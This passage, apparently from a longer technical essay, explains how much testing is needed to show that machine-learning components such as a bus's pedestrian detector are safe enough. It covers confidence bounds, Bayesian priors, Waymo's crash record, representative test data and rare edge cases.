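An operator may reply that none of this matters much, because the detector does not drive the bus alone. In principle this is right, since engineers can build a safe system around an unreliable model. *Safety* illustrates the principle with a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and explode more violently. A pressure-release valve can make a tank with thinner walls safer.

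But the reply is a further claim about safety, and it needs its own evidence. The relevant quantity is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{detector misses}) \times P(\text{backup fails} \mid \text{detector misses}).$$

The last term is the backup's failure rate in encounters where the detector has failed. Suppose a radar misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. If its misses are independent of the detector's, the two together miss one in ten million, which meets the operator's target. If the radar misses one in 100 of the pedestrians the detector misses, perhaps because both struggle with small children, the combined rate is one in 100,000, which is 100 times too high. The radar's overall miss rate could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the operator has to test the radar on encounters that the detector missed, and the test set contains only 20 of those.

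Some errors are also hard to catch. Liao and colleagues note that a vehicle's path-planning software cannot reliably avoid an undetected obstacle unless it drives so cautiously that performance suffers. Developers can add a monitor that rejects images in which the detector has probably missed someone. The monitor also needs testing, and *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) measures the share of people in the accepted images that the detector finds. A monitor that rejected images at random would leave this share unchanged.

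Human backups need testing as well. Wu and colleagues argue that workload and time pressure weaken doctors' checks on a model's advice, and that errors are harder to notice when the model is usually right. In their randomised study of 101 physicians, access to a language model improved the physicians' plans, but they often left out the model's good recommendations. The researchers also found that teams of language models from different companies that checked one another did better than models that reviewed their own work, probably because the teams' errors overlapped less.

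## How much a given number of tests can show

The number of tests limits what the operator can conclude from them, even if every other premise of the argument holds: the test encounters are independent, they come from the streets the buses will use, and every miss matters.

### Tests without a failure

The best possible result is no misses at all. If the detector's true miss rate is $p$, the probability that it gets through $n$ independent encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers commonly ask for 95% confidence in a claimed rate $p$, which means that a detector with that rate or a worse one would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

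$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $n$ gives the failure-free bound:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(0.05)$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

Showing a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, which is feasible for many developers. The operator's target of one in ten million would take about 30 million, or 30 years of the fleet's use. Even with no misses, the 20,000 test encounters would support only a rate of about one in 6,700, which is 1,500 times the target.

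A detector can also meet the target and still fail the test. One that exactly met it would miss three times on average in 30 million encounters, so it would have a 5% chance of passing. One with a tenth of the target miss rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. If the operator decided in advance to allow one miss, the test would need about 47 million encounters. Engineers can sometimes shorten such tests by oversampling dangerous cases and correcting for the oversampling, but the bound still applies to ordinary random testing.

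The probability that a detector meets the target depends on both the test result and how plausible such a good detector was before the test, so 95% confidence does not imply a 95% probability, though people often read it that way. If only one detector in a thousand is that good, most of those that pass may have passed by luck.

### Confidence limits for the 20 misses

The detector in the running example missed 20 people. The upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 0.145%, the rate at which there would have been a 5% chance of 20 or fewer misses. The fleet could therefore have about 1,450 misses a year instead of the expected 1,000. The corresponding lower limit is about 0.066%.

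Testing on 20,000 encounters is enough to estimate this detector's miss rate fairly well, and more than enough to show that it fails to meet the target. If a detector met the target, only about one in 500 test sets of this size would contain any misses. Small samples can therefore show that a detector is bad, even though they cannot confirm that one is very good.

All these figures assume independent encounters. If most of the 20 misses came from one rainy evening, the true uncertainty is larger. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for such dependence in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous run has failed.

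### What a clean record predicts

An operator may care more about how long the system will keep working than about confidence limits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this question for the software in aircraft, trains and industrial plants, where requirements can be as strict as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior distribution expressing what an observer believes before the test and uses the test results to update it to a posterior distribution.

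Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$ and has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini treat every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible beforehand. The posterior density is then $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. At a given $\lambda$ the program survives a further $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging over the posterior gives

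$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda \;=\; \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first have seen a billion, which is more than 100,000 years. The same formula holds approximately when counting encounters instead of hours. If the detector had found all 20,000 pedestrians in the test, it would have about a 2% chance of detecting all of the next million that the fleet encounters.

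Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers know something about how they built the program. They therefore ask what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already give it a 45.8% chance, and the test raises this to 50%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief, so the observer needs a good reason for it.

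One possible reason is the developer's record. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ previous uses, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the expected probability of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the new program falls short. Littlewood and Strigini also consider mathematical proofs, backup programs by separate teams, and combining several kinds of evidence. They expect these to help somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. They suggest designing the rest of the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, no one could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

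### Test times for aircraft and cars

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, had come to much the same conclusion at NASA without using prior beliefs. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If the chance of failure is the same for every input, testers running one copy of the system can expect to wait about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1,141,550 years, for a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure probability. Butler and Finelli add that the problem would be harder if that probability changed over time.

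They also examined a popular way of trying to avoid the long test time, in which several teams write separate versions of the same program and the system follows the majority. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, the system's calculated chance of failure is about one in 100 million per hour. If the failures aren't independent, it could be as high as about one in 100 per hour. To show that two versions rarely fail together, testers have to estimate a probability as small as the one they wanted for the whole system, which takes as long as the original testing.

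*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the best-known calculation of this kind, compares hypothetical driverless cars with American drivers, whose rates in 2013 were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars' rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
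| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars' rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the failure-free bound, since 3 divided by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. If the tester accepts a 50% chance of missing the improvement, 5 billion miles are enough instead of 11 billion.

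These figures depend on the assumptions that the failure rate is constant, that the cars can drive everywhere, and that the human rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock describe the last assumption as optimistic, because police miss many crashes and human driving has become safer (the death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994). The required mileage also depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles, whereas showing a very large reduction would take far fewer miles than the table lists.

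*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the binomial distribution. The inaccuracy also makes little difference to the larger figures, because each implies more than 40 deaths.

The software researcher Derek Jones raises another objection in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Chambers (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He asks why anyone would test with only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all. A fleet of 100,000 cars would be on the road only after somebody had decided that the cars were safe enough.

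### Adding evidence from before the tests

Developers already know something about a driverless car before they put it on the road. A full Bayesian analysis can use this knowledge, but it needs a complete prior distribution, which an assessor can rarely justify. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the assessor is more likely to have a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

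Conservative Bayesian inference works with such partial beliefs. In the version by Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, the assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method selects the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. For a clean record, this pessimistic prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest on a rate just above the claimed limit $p$, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. For very small rates, the number of failure-free miles needed for a confidence $c$ is approximately

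$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right).$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human death rate, $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile, with an engineering goal 100 times stricter. An assessor who is 90% confident before the test driving that the car meets the goal has $\theta = 0.9$. To be 95% confident afterwards, the logarithm is $\ln(19 \times 1/9)$, or about 0.75, and the car must drive 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million miles.

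For the bus operator, 90% prior confidence in a miss rate of one in a billion would reduce the test from 30 million encounters to about 7.5 million. With 95% prior confidence, the logarithm is zero, so the operator needs no test. These reductions come from the prior confidence rather than from new evidence, so the safety claim depends more heavily on whatever justified that confidence.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They concede that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the levels of safety now wanted from driverless cars. After one death, the method also requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as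 equally plausible.

Critics doubt that priors can save much testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce road testing, concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify driving fewer miles. It also describes a dispute about supposedly uninformative priors. A flat prior treats all rates alike, while the widely used Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near zero. For the target of one in ten million, the operator needs about 30 million clean encounters with a flat prior and about 19 million with the Jeffreys prior, despite knowing no more about the detector. Conservative inference avoids this arbitrary choice, but its result still depends on $\theta$, which the assessor has to justify.

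### Waymo's crash record

Direct statistics can still show that a system is safer when the outcome is common enough and the improvement large enough. The clearest case is Waymo, which runs a taxi service without human drivers in several American cities. The literature review in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that, at 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

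By January 2025 the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, the peer-reviewed study of those miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues could also draw statistical conclusions about serious injuries. Waymo's rates of crashes with any injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment were significantly lower than the human benchmarks. The largest reduction came from collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. The researchers found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

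Quartz reported that the total exceeded 220 million miles through March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury. Waymo's later figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, show 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo had about three crashes of the more serious kind, where human drivers would have had 58. If the human figure is exact, a count of three gives a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

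Results for a single city need more care. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars have driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, which counts as a 100% reduction. Human drivers, at 0.22 serious crashes per million miles, would have about two on average over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have a 15% chance of having none.

The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The company therefore uses local data for similar vehicles and roads, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is about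 two thirds lower than even the human rate in Phoenix, the lowest of the five cities, so only a very large error in the benchmark would remove the advantage.

A stricter comparison would leave out drunk and distracted drivers, but nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with recent models, which have better safety equipment than older cars. Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower than for the recent models and 92% lower than for all cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark, which is closer to Waymo's work. It covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles, far too few for conclusions about serious injuries.

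Quartz also reports objections to the recent figures. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, there have still been few severe crashes, and much of the research comes from Waymo or its partners. The first objection limits the result to the places and roads studied. The last is partly valid, but Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file such reports. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are consistent with the recent figures, but this comparison cannot show how often the cars crash.

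Waymo's record of 271 million miles is still too short to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance at the national rate used in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles required. Waymo says it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately. A system with a low overall crash rate can also still have rare faults, such as those for which Waymo has recalled its software.

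### Evidence from earlier versions

Every calculation so far assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo's 271 million miles cover many versions of its software. The company combines the versions because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. It points out that researchers on emergency braking likewise combine systems from different manufacturers, and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. The combined figure is a good measure of how safe the service has been. Waymo relies on separate tests and its safety case to decide whether to release a new version.

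A change can do more harm than all the earlier improvements did good because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate. The only direct way to rule out such an increase is to run the repaired program for a long time. They also cite evidence that some large programs reach a stage at which another repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

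A steady trend of improvement does not remove this risk. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's early road tests, in which human drivers took over from the car 528 times. The better models all predicted that the cars would typically go 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next takeover. But Zhao and colleagues warn against using such forecasts to show that a system is safe. If the latest update made the car much more dangerous, the forecast would stay the same until the next failure.

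Chambers, a systems engineer, takes the strictest view, that changing one line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates all claims from past operation. His example is a single faulty firewall rule that disrupted much of the internet in July 2019. This is too strict as a general rule because engineers can sometimes show that a change does not affect the function they tested. But it is a reasonable starting point for neural networks, because retraining can alter millions of parameters at once and nobody can tell what the effect will be by inspecting them. A retrained pedestrian detector might still miss 20 people in 20,000, but they could be a different 20 and include more children.

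If the bus operator updates the detector every three months and counts only encounters since the last update, each version gets about 250,000 encounters, far fewer than the 30 million needed to support the target. With no misses in that period, the operator can claim only that the miss rate is below about one in 83,000, which is 120 times the target.

To use evidence from an older version, the operator needs an argument that the new version resembles it in the ways that matter for safety. Zhao and colleagues consider the argument that an unchanged safety subsystem prevents most accidents, so the overall accident rate stays roughly constant as the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new learned part makes different mistakes, which the safety subsystem may be worse at catching.

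## Whether the test data represent the conditions of use

All of these sample-size calculations treat the test encounters as a random sample of the encounters the fleet will have in service, which statisticians call the target population. For the bus operator, this is every encounter between a bus and a pedestrian while the detector is in use. Test data are representative if they contain each kind of encounter in roughly the same proportion as the target population.

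Coverage and size are also easy to mistake for representativeness. A test set covers the operational design domain if it includes every condition in which the buses may run, even if only one encounter is at night. A large test set can be unrepresentative too, since ten million encounters on sunny afternoons would give the operator no information about performance in rain.

Suppose that 19,000 of the 20,000 test encounters in the running example took place by day and 1,000 at night. The detector missed 15 people by day (0.08%) and 5 at night (0.5%), which gives the familiar 20 misses. If 30% of the fleet's encounters happen at night, the expected miss rate is

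$$0.7 \times \frac{15}{19{,}000} + 0.3 \times \frac{5}{1{,}000} \approx 0.00205,$$

or about 0.2%. This is twice the test figure, and it means about 2,050 misses a year instead of 1,000, even though the test set covered both day and night. It is also well above 0.145%, the upper 95% confidence limit on the detector's miss rate. That limit allows for bad luck in the draw but not for the wrong mix of cases. Two million encounters in the same proportions would again give about 0.1%, with a much narrower margin around the wrong number.

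### Reweighting by stratum

The calculation above is an example of stratified reweighting. Engineers divide the target population into groups, called strata, and measure the error rate in each:

$$R = \sum_h W_h \, r_h$$

Here $r_h$ is the error rate in stratum $h$, and $W_h$ is that stratum's share of actual use, which comes from the operational profile.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the method with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while a colleague who reverses the numbers reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers would have reached this figure by reweighting their results to match that ratio.

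A test set therefore doesn't need to match the proportions of conditions in use, as long as those proportions are known. Different proportions can even give a more precise estimate. If the operator had split the 20,000 tests evenly between day and night, the standard error of the reweighted rate would have been about 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.07.

The reweighted figure is imprecise because there were only 1,000 night encounters. Five misses in 1,000 are compatible with a night-time rate from 0.16% to 1.16%, so the overall rate could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 0.4%. Uncertainty about the weights matters less here, since the overall rate would be 0.16% if night's share were 20% and 0.25% if it were 40%.

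Reweighting can also fail if the strata do not separate conditions with different miss rates. Suppose all five night-time misses happened in 100 encounters on unlit streets, and the other 900 night encounters were under street lamps. If half of the fleet's night encounters are on unlit streets, the night-time miss rate is 2.5% and the overall rate is about 0.8%, four times the figure obtained by reweighting for day and night alone.

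Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the strata until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. He concedes that this is hardly possible systematically, but argues that a rough model of the population is better than none. Finer strata also contain fewer tests. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 strata, with an average of fewer than 20 of the operator's encounters in each.

The conditions that engineers think of may not be the ones that affect the model's performance. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, warn that conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog and rain, may differ from those that cause a neural network to make errors. In one of their examples, a detector reported street art as a bus. They propose probing the model to find the conditions in which it works, but are unsure how feasible this is.

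### Image collections as quota samples

Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that reweighting can correct most image test sets. They compare these sets to the quota samples of opinion research, in which an interviewer must question, say, 50 men and 50 women but may pick whoever is convenient. Makers of image sets likewise choose the classes, often set the number of images in each, and then fill the quotas with a search engine or a camera.

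A quota sample gives reliable estimates only under strong conditions. The groups must account for how likely each unit was to enter the sample, and selection within each group must be close to random. A reliable outside source must give the true size of each group, and units that never enter the sample must resemble those that do. Nobody can check this last condition for a collection of web images, because a photograph that is not online has no chance of selection.

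Goldman and Tsotsos express the problem with a formula for the mean squared error of the measured accuracy:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2$$

$N$ is the number of images in the target population, $n$ is the number in the test set, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's results across the population. The important term is $\rho$, the correlation between an image being in the test set and the model getting it right. In a random sample, $\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$ is $1/(N-1)$, so the error shrinks as $n$ grows. If nobody knows how the test images were selected, the only safe assumption is the largest mathematically possible $\rho^2$. Then $n$ cancels out, and the bound on the error is about $\sigma^2$ whatever the test set's size.

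Even a very small correlation $\rho$ between being in the test set and being detected can seriously distort the measured miss rate. Over ten years the fleet would have ten million encounters. In that population, the test set's surplus of daytime encounters produces a correlation of about 0.001, yet it halved the measured miss rate. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the test set alone. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

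Another of their figures is too pessimistic for rare failures. They calculate that with an $\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$ of 0.01, even a sample of half the population could typically be wrong by up to 5 percentage points. But if the true miss rate is 0.1%, a sample that size can be wrong by at most 0.1 points, which happens if it contains all of the misses or none of them. That error would still matter, because a detector with no misses in the sample would look perfect. Their bound describes the worst case, so it shows that a quota sample's estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate, but not that it is usually far off.

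If researchers collect every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, and X-rays there change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays. Using it for neighbouring hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

The bus operator can use the same approach. It has a record of every hour its buses drove, though no list of all possible images of pedestrians, so it can pick moments at random from a year of recordings and pay people to label them. The cameras must record continuously, because if they save footage only when the detector reports somebody, the people the detector missed never enter the sample. The result applies to those routes and that year, and later changes in traffic can make it out of date.

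Goldman and Tsotsos recommend judging models by how they reach their decisions rather than by accuracy. This could reveal that a detector relies on the wrong features, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. They restrict their argument to cases where someone must show that the failure rate is below a threshold, and a properly drawn sample is still the most direct evidence for that.

### A reliability model based on the operational profile

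Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, take the idea of strata much further. They divide the whole space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the model fails in each, and weight the results by the operational profile. Their simplest example is a set of points in a square, each with one of two labels. The method has four steps:

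1. Divide the space into cells. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the researchers choose cells with sides of 0.004 and assume that each has a single right answer. This gives 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the profile. They place a smooth hump over every data point and add the humps together, a technique called kernel density estimation. The total height over a cell indicates how likely the next input is to fall there.
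3. Estimate the failure rate in each cell by giving the model random points from it. The label of any data in the cell counts as the right answer. In an empty cell, the majority of the model's own answers counts as right. A cell with conflicting labels counts as a certain failure.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability and add up the products. The uncertainties of the separate estimates combine into an upper confidence limit.

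Photographs have too many pixels for the researchers to estimate the profile directly, so they use a second neural network to compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers and estimate the profile from those. They then test the model on slightly altered versions of randomly selected images.

The results for three sets of points are surprising:

| Data set | Error on held-out data | Estimated failure rate | Reported upper limit (97.5%) |
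|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

All three upper limits are below the error on held-out data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But if the held-out points follow the operational profile, their error rate is already an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, and a gap as large as that between a held-out error of 1.8% and an upper limit of 0.49% is worrying. The treatment of empty cells may be partly responsible, because a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell is scored as making no errors there. An operator who relied on these limits could be badly overconfident.

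The method revealed more on images. For ordinary models trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average failure rate around the images was higher than the held-out error, so the usual test had missed a weakness. Training the models on deliberately altered images reduced the estimated failure rates. But the same kind of training cut the average precision of a robot's traffic-sign detector from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a large loss can make a model less reliable overall.

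One of the seven assumptions Dong and colleagues list is that the data follow the operational profile. They admit this may not hold, because developers usually collect balanced training data so that the model learns every class. They suggest rebuilding the profile from historical records, expert knowledge and simulation. The profile can be rebuilt without labels, so the bus operator could start with months of unlabelled video. They also describe several problems as still open, including how to learn a profile over complex images from sparse data and how to determine the right answer for unlabelled data.

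### What the European aviation regulator asks for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for both coverage, which it calls completeness, and representativeness. Its guidance on machine learning contains four relevant items, which Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, summarise:

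- DA-04: developers state how complete and representative the training, validation and test data must be, and document where the data came from.
- DM-07-2: developers check that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs, for example with a statistical test on each operating parameter.
- DM-08: developers verify that the test data cover the whole operational design domain and are representative enough.
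- LM-16: the tests cover combinations of parameters, taken in pairs.

EASA also wants evidence that the domain has no gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension for each parameter. Ten parameters with ten ranges each produce ten billion boxes, and no test set can fill them all. Taken in pairs, the same parameters have only 4,500 combinations of ranges. Covering every pair is feasible, but the tests can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

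The guidance sets no numerical thresholds for representativeness. It dates from March 2024, and EASA (2026) describes it as a step towards future rules. The agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a new issue of the guidance in June 2026.

### Measuring the match

Stefani and colleagues tried several measures on simulated flights with two neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. They first used the chi-squared test, one of the methods EASA mentions, which checks whether the difference between the data and the target distribution could be due to chance. With nearly two million records, the test rejected even a parameter whose distribution almost exactly matched its target, because even a trivial difference is statistically significant in a large enough data set.

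They therefore turned to two measures of how large the difference is. With $P$ as the target distribution, $Q$ as the distribution in the data, and $n$ as the number of records, these are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Cramér's V:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}$$

Both are zero for a perfect match. For the bus detector's test set, with 5% of encounters at night instead of 30%, the divergence is 0.32 and V is 0.55. On the researchers' provisional scales, these would be "poor" and "fail", respectively.

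The simulated flights show that data can have high coverage without being representative. The data on relative altitude filled about 90% of the 100 bins into which the researchers had divided the permitted range. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of level, so the divergence was 1.04, more than twice the researchers' failure threshold of 0.5.

The same altitudes scored "good" on Cramér's V, but the published values of V do not seem to fit the formula. For example, a divergence of 0.024 for the distance between the aircraft implies a V of about 0.2, but the paper reports 0.02.

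The measured mismatch depends on the target distribution, so the altitude data may not be at fault. Stefani and colleagues had no operational records and assumed a broad bell curve as the target. They acknowledge that real encounters probably do cluster near small altitude differences.

They also checked one parameter at a time, so a bus test set could have the right shares of night encounters and of children but include no children at night. These measures also don't account for how the model performs. If the detector missed the same share of people by day and by night, the wrong mix of day and night encounters would not change its overall miss rate.

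Recorded data can help define the operating conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, centre a smooth, peaked function on each recorded condition and count a new condition as inside the domain if the functions' combined value there is above a threshold. They merge near-identical records first, so a condition that occurred a thousand times has no more influence than one that occurred once. The resulting domain shows which conditions a system operates in but not how often each occurs, so it can support a claim that test data cover those conditions, but not that the data contain them in realistic proportions.

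In Wiesbrock's method, engineers state how often each condition occurs, such as rain or a sharp curve in a railway line, and how some conditions depend on others. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations, from which testers can draw representative cases. The engineers' inputs come partly from judgement, so they need checking against records of actual operation. This check could use the visit counts that Christensen and colleagues store but do not use to define the shape of their domain.

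## Rare cases that a test set misses

Even a representative test set leaves out most very rare cases. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves somebody carrying a mattress across the road. A random sample of 20,000 encounters has an 82% chance of including no such encounter, but the fleet would have about ten a year.

### Kinds of unusual case

Engineers use several overlapping terms for unusual inputs:

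- An edge case has one condition at its extreme, such as a sun so low that it shines straight into the camera.
- A corner case combines two or more extremes, such as a low sun and a flooded road that reflects it.
- An out-of-distribution input comes from conditions that the data collectors did not sample. If they filmed only on sunny days, rain is out of distribution.
- A rare but in-distribution input comes from conditions they did sample, but is so uncommon that the data happen to contain no example. Spilled oil on a dry road is one.

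The rain and oil examples come from Koopman's essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, which compares a rare but in-distribution case to a lottery jackpot. A million tickets will almost certainly not include a jackpot winner if the odds are one in 292 million, even though the winning ticket belongs to the same lottery. More data of the same kind will eventually include an oil spill, but it will never include rain, because rain is outside the distribution being sampled.

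Some unusual cases involve only familiar objects. Any adequate training set for driving contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a vehicle should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a road worker is holding the pole, the vehicle must wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". High-visibility clothing may help to tell the two apart, but the roadworks could be out of sight round the corner.

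Koopman prefers a broader definition, in which an edge case is anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. An ice cream van in winter would be an example. This definition prevents a company from excusing a failure by calling the situation rare. But, as he accepts, it also makes every error an edge case unless the equipment was faulty, so the term no longer explains why an error happened. The main difficulty for a safety argument is that randomly splitting one data set tends to leave the same gaps in the training and test sets, and the test then cannot reveal what the model never learned.

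### The heavy-tail calculation

How much a developer gains by finding and fixing rare failures depends on how many kinds there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cases. In both, a self-driving car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
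| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during the test | all 100, about ten times each | about 1,000, nearly all once |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | potentially unlimited | 1.01 million miles |

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, the expected number of sightings of each kind is 0.01, so each has a chance of $1 - e^{-0.01}$, or about 1%, of appearing at least once. The developers fix the roughly 1% of kinds that appear, and the rate of surprises falls from 1 to 0.99 per million miles. They would need about 69 billion miles of testing to halve the rate.

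The calculation assumes that all kinds of surprise are equally common, but in practice their frequencies probably vary. Suppose 50 common kinds cause half of the surprises and 50,000 rare kinds cause the other half. The first billion miles of testing and fixing would double the distance between surprises to 2.02 million miles. The next billion would raise it only to 2.04 million, so a developer who extrapolated from the early progress would greatly overestimate the later gains.

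Another assumption is that each fix works and removes only one kind of surprise. The limit of one kind may be too pessimistic, since a model retrained on one hand-held sign may well learn to handle others. If each fix removed 100 related kinds, the same billion miles would remove about 63% of the surprises instead of 1%. The dispute about the long tail is therefore largely about how far fixes generalise, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

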